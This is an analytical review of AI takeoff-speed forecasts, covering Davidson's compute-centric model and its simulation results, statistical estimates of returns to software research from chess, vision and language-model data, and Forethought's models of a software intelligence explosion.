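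Capital limits how much automation can raise output and speed up research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold, though a footnote in the full report gives fourfold for GDP. He thinks a billion brilliant minds could speed up chip design far more than house building.

Better software affects the next step in two ways. It makes the next training run more capable, so AI can do more kinds of task, and it lets the same chips run more copies on the tasks AI already does. To find out when these effects outweigh rising human investment, the *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simpler version with σ = 1, in which growth rates just add:

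growth of research effort = (1−x) · growth of human labour + x · growth of effective compute.

If effective compute grows by 1.00 log points a year and AI does a share x of the work, AI contributes x to the annual growth of software research. This exceeds the 0.25 from human hiring once x passes 25%. In hardware research, machines keep 30% of the work, so AI contributes 0.7x, which exceeds the 0.17 from human investment at about the same share. For spending on chips, AI contributes 0.5x through GDP growth, which exceeds the assumed 0.22 only when x is about 45%. Limited substitution raises all these thresholds, to perhaps 35% for software. The investment forecasts therefore matter most before and early in takeoff, and the returns to research matter more later.

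The same σ = 1 version can be used to test whether each feedback loop sustains itself once AI does all the cognitive work. With physical equipment still accounting for 30% of hardware research, r has to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for chip progress to accelerate on its own. Davidson's estimate of 5.2 is far above that, so production delays are the main obstacle. For software, his central estimate of r is only 1.25, so the loop can't sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips if experiments account for more than a fifth of the work. Davidson still considers a software-only singularity more likely than not, partly because other estimates of r are higher.

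### Five years, then three

The minimum gain from automation is enough to explain the fall from 12 years to 5, a speed-up of roughly 2.5 times. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do, x, rises by an equal amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute, and progress runs at 1/(1−x) times its normal speed, which is the minimum gain. Going from 20% to 100% then takes 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, which is 2.5 times faster. The close match is partly luck, since this calculation leaves out diminishing returns, production delays and any gain above the minimum.

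In this calculation, three-quarters of the takeoff has passed by the time AI can do 60% of tasks. Davidson's simulations are similarly uneven. The table gives median doubling times, in years, from the runs described below.

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
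| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Five years before the end, chips and software are improving only slightly faster than they were five years earlier, so those two trends would give little warning. World output reacts sooner in the table, but in the model AI starts work as soon as it can, so the output figures are probably too high.

The five-year result uses a single best guess for each parameter. To account for uncertainty in these guesses, Davidson and Epoch AI ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations. For each parameter, half the draws fall between a conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. Some parameters are correlated, so if spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on chips usually does too.

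In his summary, Davidson reports a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5, counting only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Elsewhere in the summary, he gives a 90th percentile of about 11. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, apparently for another version of the analysis.

The median is below five years for two reasons. First, Davidson redrew the parameters whenever a combination implied that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many combinations of an easy AGI and a wide gap, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. Second, in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than the economy, so AI already does most of the research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. These runs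 lower the median by another year. If takeoff is instead measured from when AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research to when it can do 100%, the median is 4.3 years.

Davidson adjusts this distribution to get his own forecast. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump suddenly, and lengthens the typical takeoff by about 30% to account for delays that the model omits. His median is still 3 years, but his 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.3 and 20 years.

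### Why an easier AGI makes for a faster takeoff

In the model, if AGI takes less compute than expected, it arrives sooner and takeoff is shorter. One reason is that the gap has an upper limit. If AGI needs only 3 OOMs more effective compute than the largest run so far, the gap must be under 3 OOMs.

The other reason is that companies have more room to raise the training share during takeoff if AGI is easy. A company can then still raise its share tenfold or more after AI reaches the 20% level, whereas if AGI is hard, companies have used up that room by then. Most of the simulated takeoffs that last less than a year result from a small gap combined with a lot of room to raise the training share.

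Davidson reran the analysis with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff duration fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.5 and 6.1 years.

If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because the 20% level is easier to reach and AI starts speeding up research earlier. The common assumption that early AGI and sudden takeoff go together therefore holds when the requirement for AGI is low, but not when the only change is a narrower gap.

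### Which parameters move the result

Davidson and Epoch AI also varied each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. Davidson ranks the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed:

1. the compute needed to train AGI
2. the effective compute gap
3. λ, which describes how much parallel research is duplicated
4. the returns to software research
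5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the economy
6. how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold research back
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

Davidson had some of his best data on investment growth and the returns to hardware research, but neither is on the list. The estimates for the top two parameters come from comparisons with brains and impressions of language models. Better spending data would therefore narrow the forecast less than one might hope.

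λ matters even though estimates of r already allow for duplicated work, because automation enlarges the research workforce very suddenly. In an example from Davidson's full report, 20,000 people currently double software efficiency in two years, and the work becomes 100 times harder by the time AGI exists. Keeping up the two-year pace would then take 2 million people. If companies can instead run 100 million AGIs, research effort is 50 times what that pace requires. With λ = 1, the next doubling takes about two weeks (Davidson writes "~1 months"). With λ = 0.5, research goes only seven times as fast and the doubling takes three and a half months.

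Including longer thinking, the last item on the list, in Davidson's best-guess simulation brings full automation about five years closer. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks that with trillions of AI copies available, longer thinking could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs.

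The ranking is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls it the result of "a superficial sensitivity analysis". *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a written critique that Davidson received, objects to changing one parameter at a time because a parameter may matter little at the default settings and a great deal at others. For example, the growth of the training share matters much more when the gap is small. The reviewer proposed averaging each parameter's effect over many settings of the others, and testing the parameters in pairs.

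### Objections and replies

Investment in the model doesn't depend on profits. If AI companies create enormous value but competition forces their prices down, they may be unable to pay for the next training run, and takeoff would be slower than in the simulation. Very high profits would have the opposite effect. Davidson lists the missing link to profits as a limitation but doesn't adjust his final forecast for it. He thinks one of his spending rules is too cautious, because it assumes AI speeds up chip production only as much as it speeds up the whole economy, while he expects companies to direct AI towards chip factories first. Later models replace the fixed rates with investors who choose how much to spend.

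The model also assumes that AI is used as soon as it is developed, and that workers whose tasks it takes over move to other tasks at once. Davidson replies that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, which have no customers to reassure and face less regulation. He also counts a task only if organisations could adapt to automating it within a year, so his definition of the gap already includes part of the delay. The reviewer doubts that a narrower gap can stand in for real delays. Software progress can accelerate without limit only if the time between a discovery and its use shrinks towards zero. If that time never falls below three months, improvements can't build on one another more than four times a year, however many AI researchers there are.

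This objection is stronger for the economy than for research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but that its actual use will take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks, provided AI does what people intend. The three-year figure is a forecast of what AI could do, and measured GDP could lag years behind it.

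The model also omits training data. Kannegieter, who published a review at Davidson's encouragement, gives five arguments for later dates and raises concerns about the supply of good data. Davidson accepts that data could slow takeoff if it is slow to collect, but says it could speed takeoff up if companies can expand the supply quickly. He suggests measuring a combined gap that developers could cross with either more compute or better data. Investment and automation would help with data as they do with chips, but the stock of high-quality data, unlike compute, had no long record of rapid growth to extrapolate from.

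The most consequential dispute is over the estimate that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP. Davidson started from Cotra's comparisons with brains, which gave a median of 10^35 FLOP for AI that transforms the economy, and multiplied it by ten because AGI is more demanding. The reviewer didn't trust such comparisons, and would not have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections. The reviewer also questioned the assumption that a better algorithm multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. When transformers, the networks behind modern language models, replaced an older design, their advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the change would be worth about 150 times more than a fixed multiplier suggests. Three such advances would multiply to a factor of several million.

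The reviewer therefore expected a faster and earlier takeoff than Davidson did, perhaps through a new trick in "chain of thought", where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Models built on this idea appeared in 2024, and Epoch AI's capability index has since risen more than twice as fast as it did for models without reasoning. This gives the reviewer some support, but it is well short of the sudden leap to AGI that the reviewer had in mind.

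The same reviewer thought Davidson's estimate of the gap was too low. The reviewer argued that because AI's abilities are uneven, comparisons of brains give only a lower bound, so Davidson should have relied on the larger estimates from language models instead of averaging the two. A wider gap would make takeoff slower if the model's other assumptions hold.

The critique also proposes tests, such as starting the model in 2012 to see whether it reproduces the next ten years. The years since 2023 allow a rough test. The largest known training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Even if software efficiency had doubled every year since 2020, which is much faster than Davidson assumed, that run would still be almost 4 OOMs short of the 10^32 FLOP at which his central scenario has AI doing 20% of tasks. Yet the spending boom he expected when AI did 6% of tasks was already under way. Investors may have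 moved earlier than he expected, but the boom is easier to explain if the training requirement is well below 10^36 FLOP.

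## Estimating research returns from chess, vision and language models

Davidson estimated r for software by dividing one rough growth rate by another and then halving the result. Two later studies fitted the law of motion to data with proper statistics. Erdil and colleagues did this for a chess program and four other kinds of software, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended the work to language models. The central estimates are about 0.83 for chess and between 1.2 and 1.9 for fields of AI. These fall on either side of the threshold of 1, so the choice between them matters a great deal.

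### Eleven years of a chess program

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. Its record is far more detailed than any AI field's, with 255 measurements of playing strength up to 2024. Erdil and colleagues convert gains in its Elo rating, the usual scale for chess strength, into software efficiency. They count a gain of 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling a program's computing time would raise its rating by about that much.

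The chess estimate measures research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, rather than by the number of programmers. Fishtest is the network of computers on which developers try out changes to the chess program Stockfish.

Erdil and colleagues estimate λ and β by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that would have made the observed record most probable. Their model includes random noise, and ordinary bell-curve noise fits badly because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network to judge positions. They therefore use a kind of noise that allows sudden jumps. They get a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08), a β of 0.48 (0.07) and an r of 0.83 (0.15). If the estimation errors are roughly normal, the 90% interval for r runs from 0.58 to 1.07.

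The shortcut of dividing growth rates gives a much higher estimate of r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the ratio is 2.4, almost three times the fitted r. The shortcut overstates r because efficiency growth was slowing. Under the law of motion, the growth rate of efficiency changes at a rate of λ · g_R − β · g_A. With the fitted exponents, this is 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55, or −0.17, which means the growth rate was falling by about 17% a year.

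Even with this much data, the evidence that effort drives progress is inconclusive. A standard statistical test rejects the hypothesis that testing has no effect (p = 0.004). But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and predicted the rest, it did only slightly better than a model that ignores effort. They also can't rule out reverse causation, with people running more tests when chess programming looks promising.

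### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than its parts

Chess is unusual because its data allow separate estimates of λ and β. In most fields, research effort and technology have both grown smoothly, which makes the two exponents hard to separate.

Suppose effort has grown by 0.5 log points a year and software efficiency by 0.75. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, rising effort adds 0.15 log points a year to the pace of progress, and ideas becoming harder to find subtracts 0.15. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1, the two effects are 0.75 each and again cancel. Both pairs predict the same steady growth, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But the ratio r = λ/β, which is 1.5 for both pairs, can be estimated from the data.

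A sudden change in effort would distinguish the two cases. If effort doubled overnight, progress would speed up by 23% with a λ of 0.3 and would almost triple with a λ of 1.5. Automating research would be a change of this kind, so its effect would depend heavily on λ, which is hard to estimate from smooth historical data.

Erdil and colleagues show how severe the problem can be using Bloom and colleagues' US productivity data. The logarithms of research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so for separating λ from β, the 67 yearly observations are equivalent to only about three. The estimates are 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51). The ratio λ/β is estimated more precisely, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ is positive, which the same data can't quite establish.

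### Estimates from a single trend

Software progress in AI is usually recorded as one average growth rate over several years. Maximum likelihood can't work with that, so both studies use Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it with the available data. Erdil and colleagues start with a median of 1 for r and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

In computer vision, for example, software efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Erdil and colleagues combine this trend with the number of authors publishing in the field, taken from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. This narrows the interval for r to 0.82–2.42, a factor of three, but the interval for λ is still 0.29–6.02, a factor of 21.

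Ho and Whitfill use the same method with counts of papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their central estimates as a range and lists the intervals without naming the fields. The table below assigns the intervals to fields in the order Ho and Whitfill discuss them. Its last row comes from a different method, based on OpenAI's staff and compute.

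| Study | Field | Measure of effort | λ | β | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | tests per day | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) |
| | Computer vision | authors | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| | Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| | Logic solvers (SAT) | authors | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| | Linear programming | authors | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
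| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | papers | – | – | 1.2 or more (0.73–2.09) |
| | Reinforcement learning | papers | – | – | 1.2 or more (0.38–2.71) |
| | Language models | papers | – | – | about 1.9 (1.07–3.21) |
| | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | – | – | 0.96 (none) |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the intervals lie entirely above 1. One is for logic solvers, where the evidence on progress is especially thin. Erdil and colleagues took the finding that software had mattered at least as much as hardware, and assumed from it that the software doubled in efficiency every two years, like chips. The other interval is for language models, which makes that estimate the best evidence in the table for a software intelligence explosion.

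The chess result is a reason to distrust the estimate of 1.9. In chess, the one software field with a full record, the simple ratio of growth rates was almost three times too high. Bayesian estimates based on a single trend stay close to that ratio, partly because their starting assumptions treat steady exponential growth as the typical case. For computer vision, the ratio is 1.45 and the Bayesian median is 1.44. If the 1.9 estimate is too high by the same factor as in chess, the correct value is about 0.65. Nobody knows whether AI progress was slowing as it was in chess, because the data needed to tell are missing.

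The values of λ above 1 are another reason for caution. The average λ across the three fields is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

A forecast in years requires an estimate of λ − β, because the speed of an acceleration depends on it. Chan and colleagues use the averages of 1.40 and 1.01 and assume that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, it would take 3.7 years.

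The law of motion may also fail when research effort grows this fast. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much research effort is useful, but this version is harder to estimate.

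### Which research counts

Counts of language papers leave out a good deal of the research behind language models. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of the network, and Ho and Whitfill point out that this idea owes a lot to computer vision. Including all vision papers would add a lot of work unrelated to language.

Their other method avoids papers and measures what OpenAI put into research after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill weight each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. A broader accounting gives 75%, and they use the average, 67%. Research effort then grew by

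0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year.

They estimate the growth of software efficiency at 1.1, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. The choice of weight has little effect, since weights of 59% and 75% give r values of 0.99 and 0.93. The assumption of steady progress matters more, because if the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 sped up software progress, this estimate of r is too low.

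This count also leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise r. If half the relevant effort grew by 1.15 a year and the other half by 0.3, the average would be about 0.73 and r would be 1.5 instead of 0.96. Ho and Whitfill lean towards correcting r upwards, though they note that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful, since nobody knows in advance whether they will work at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues think the error could go either way, depending on how fast the missing fields grew.

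All these estimates treat effort as a single quantity, but in a software intelligence explosion AI labour would grow while compute would not. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour has a weight of only a third, every estimate of r falls by a factor of three, which puts all of theirs below 1. That adjustment depends on how well labour can replace compute, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates from company data.

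### Measuring software progress

The growth of software efficiency is at least as hard to measure as research effort. For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text:

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q.

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Bigger models and more data both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns.

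To add software progress, they assume that a model trained t years after some base year performs as if it had e^(nt) times as many parameters (N) and e^(dt) times as much data (D). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software progress raises the natural log of effective compute by n + d a year. They fit this formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on the same few text datasets. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

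Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues were cautious about that number because their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warned that recent innovations might bring little benefit in small models. The effects of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate, much like λ and β, because newer models had better algorithms and more compute at the same time. A statistical fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other.

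Later estimates vary, some lower and some higher. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) can account for growth of only 2.1-fold a year, or 0.74 log points. They also cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill, who argues that correcting for the overlap with compute may cut the total gain about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model to GPT-2's loss, or 0.94 log points a year. Chan and colleagues take their doubling time of 4.5 months, or 1.85 log points a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

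For a given growth rate of research effort, r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency. The last column shows each efficiency growth estimate divided by 1.15 log points a year, the growth rate of OpenAI's research effort. The periods don't match, so the column shows only how sensitive r is to the choice of efficiency estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Log points a year | Doubling time (months) | r if effort grows by 1.15 |
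|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 0.74 | 11 | 0.64 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | 0.94 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 8.4 | 0.86 |
| Ho and Whitfill | since late 2022 | 1.10 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| Chan and colleagues | recent years | 1.85 | 4.5 | 1.61 |

The table doesn't cover the full range of estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

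Every figure in the table is also for training, whereas the feedback loop depends on inference, the use of a trained model. If better software halves the compute needed to train an AI researcher, a company can train a better model on the same chips, but it can't run more copies of it. Training efficiency can even improve while inference efficiency gets worse. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, but those models cost considerably more to run.

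Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that doubling training efficiency improves AI researchers as much as doubling their number would. They call the assumption potentially questionable, and it could be wrong in either direction. One brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones can't, in which case better models would help more than Chan and colleagues assume. Direct evidence on running costs is hard to use because the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and part of the drop comes from cheaper hardware.

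### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues investigated where a 22,000-fold gain could have come from. They began with ablation experiments, replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch from LSTMs, the networks that processed text before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

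Some innovations were hard to test this way, so the paper uses rough values from other studies. These are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Including them brings the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

They found most of the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each kind improved with compute. The transformers' advantage grew with model size. It was about 8-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, and by extrapolation it would have been 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. A transformer with 2017-style components improved at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the later refinements help about equally at any size.

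The other gain that grows with scale came from changing how developers divided compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 rule favoured large models trained on relatively little data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and data should grow together. The old rule wasted little compute in small models but much more in large ones.

At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the paper estimates gains of 352-fold from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. In log terms, 88% of it comes from transformers and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose value depends on scale.

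The figure of 352 is extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones of 2023, and it is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap between them and transformers. The experiments also leave out reasoning models and anything else after 2023. Still, the finding that transformers gain more from scale is fairly secure, since the gap widened within the tested range.

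### What happens to r when compute stops growing

This matters for r because every estimate for AI comes from years when compute was growing fast. Suppose a developer adopts mixture-of-experts transformers, then keeps the algorithm fixed while training each new model with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this developer's software efficiency would keep rising by about 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, but would stay at 2 if measured against an ordinary transformer.

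A rise of 63% is 0.49 log points. If the developer's research staff also grew by 0.49 a year, dividing one by the other would give an r of 1, although the research had produced nothing. More generally, let measured efficiency be A = B · C^γ, where B stands for new ideas, C is the compute of a training run and γ is how strongly the advantage over older algorithms grows with scale. Then

measured r = g_A/g_R = g_B/g_R + γ · g_C/g_R.

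The last term disappears when compute stops growing. If compute rises 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, the 63% implies a γ of about 0.35. This estimate applies only to comparisons with LSTMs, and a fit across many kinds of model would probably have a smaller bias.

It is hard to say how much smaller r would be. The paper estimates that at 10^16 FLOP, all the progress of the period might have amounted to only a 20-fold gain. That is 3.0 log points, compared with 8.1 at the 2023 scale, so r would be little more than a third as large for the same research effort. But 10^16 FLOP is a tiny training run. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would stop growing at an enormous scale, where the next invention as good as the transformer would deliver its full gain from the start.

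In a later analysis, Davidson lowers his estimate of r for a related reason. Each new generation of hardware let researchers look for algorithms at a new scale, and they may have been picking the easiest ones each time. With fixed hardware, they would have no new set of easy algorithms to find. The OpenAI figure in his 2023 estimate, a doubling every 16 months in image recognition, is for one fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI's measure doubles every nine months. Using the slower rate would cut the simple ratio for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.82.

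One objection is that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they knew more compute was coming. They preferred ideas that would work well on next year's cluster to ones that saved a little at the current scale. If compute had been fixed, they would have looked for different algorithms, and we can't tell from the record what they would have found. Chan and colleagues similarly list shifting to approaches that rely less on compute as one way around a bottleneck.

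The reply is a good reason not to subtract every scale-dependent gain from r. But it doesn't justify counting growth that came from running an old algorithm on more chips, which involved no discovery. It also relies on the untested assumption that good ideas were available at a fixed scale and researchers neglected them. So r is probably lower with fixed compute than in the historical estimates, but the existing data can't show how much lower.

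Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical analysis of the same records won't help much, and they propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and compare how much software progress each group makes. Another would test how reliably algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The most informative version of that test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

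## The software-only models from Forethought

Two 2025 papers from Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, use these uncertain values of r to model what happens once AI can do all AI research, if the stock of chips stays fixed. Fixing the stock isolates the fastest part of the feedback loop but leaves out the extra progress from any chips that companies keep buying.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many would take eight months in total. If each takes three times as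 many papers, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. The threshold between the two outcomes is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

This example assumes no duplicated work (λ = 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, progress slows, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the yearly gain in leading AI systems when they wrote, from chips, spending and software combined.

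Forethought estimates r at roughly 1 to 4, then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 because compute is fixed. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the lower range is 1, the threshold for an explosion. Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is about as strong a claim as this range can support.

### The speed-up on the first day

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn the argument into a forecast. They split research effort into AI labour L and compute for experiments C:

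R = L^α · C^(1−α).

The exponent α is labour's share of the work, and the formula assumes σ = 1. If L is proportional to A and C is fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(αλ−β), so progress accelerates only if αλ/β is above 1. Davidson and Houlden call this ratio r, but if r is defined as λ/β, the ratio is α·r. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so λ/β is 2.4 and αλ/β is 1.2.

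They run a Monte Carlo analysis over these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour, α·r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software (OOMs) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, α·λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up depends on what full automation means. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In their formula, the extra copies multiply the pace of progress by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work. Faster thinking causes no duplication, so it multiplies the pace by a larger factor, 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two factors gives an initial speed-up of about 15 times.

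Surveys produced similar estimates. Five AI researchers' estimates imply a tenfold speed-up when they judged the total directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they judged each source separately. In another survey, researchers guessed that a tenth of the compute would make them 40% slower, which translates to a 21-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden settle on an eightfold speed-up, lower than any of these, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

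### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of α·r from computer vision, where software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after training | 4 |
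| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The largest upward adjustment is for capability. In this model, software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Doubling training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2.

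Much depends on that factor. As a check, they estimate the returns from running costs alone, get 1 to 2, and call this broadly consistent with their median. But the check omits the three downward adjustments that lower the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Including them would give 0.3 to 0.6, well within the range where progress fizzles out.

The cut from 4 to 3 for fixed compute also looks small if α = 0.5. If experimental compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, labour would account for only half of past progress, so the 4 should become 2 and the final estimate about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments are about as big as the leading training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't do more such experiments than before. That is a fair reason for a smaller cut, but whether the model predicts acceleration depends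 on the size of the cut.

Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 runs from a third of the median to three times the median. A log-uniform draw from it, in which every equal ratio is equally likely, is above 1 about 58% of the time. The roughly 60% chance they give for initial acceleration therefore follows from how they set the range.

### How far software can improve

Software can't improve forever, because a fixed amount of compute can only support so much capability. Davidson and Houlden use two steps to estimate how much room for improvement remains. They first compare AI training with human learning. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. They assume that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, which is 4 orders of magnitude more, and they widen this gap to a range of 2 to 6. They then list ways AI training could be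 more efficient than human learning.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 |

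Multiplying these factors gives 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper bound to 10 in case some of the gains overlap, which gives 6 to 16 OOMs in total. They estimate the gain from more data by applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The rule calls for about 20 data points per connection, but the brain has perhaps 10^14 connections and takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for brains, and most of the other factors are guesses. For comparison, the best-documented historical gain they cite is 2 OOMs in three years, for training a model equal to GPT-2.

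The limit affects progress well before software reaches it because returns fall steadily along the way, as in Davidson's 2023 simulation, and α·r reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2 with 11 OOMs to go, α·r drops below 1 after less than 2 OOMs. Acceleration in the median case is also gentle, as each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last. In Eth and Davidson's version, where λ is 1 and labour is the only input, the same returns of 1.2 would make each doubling 11% shorter than the last.

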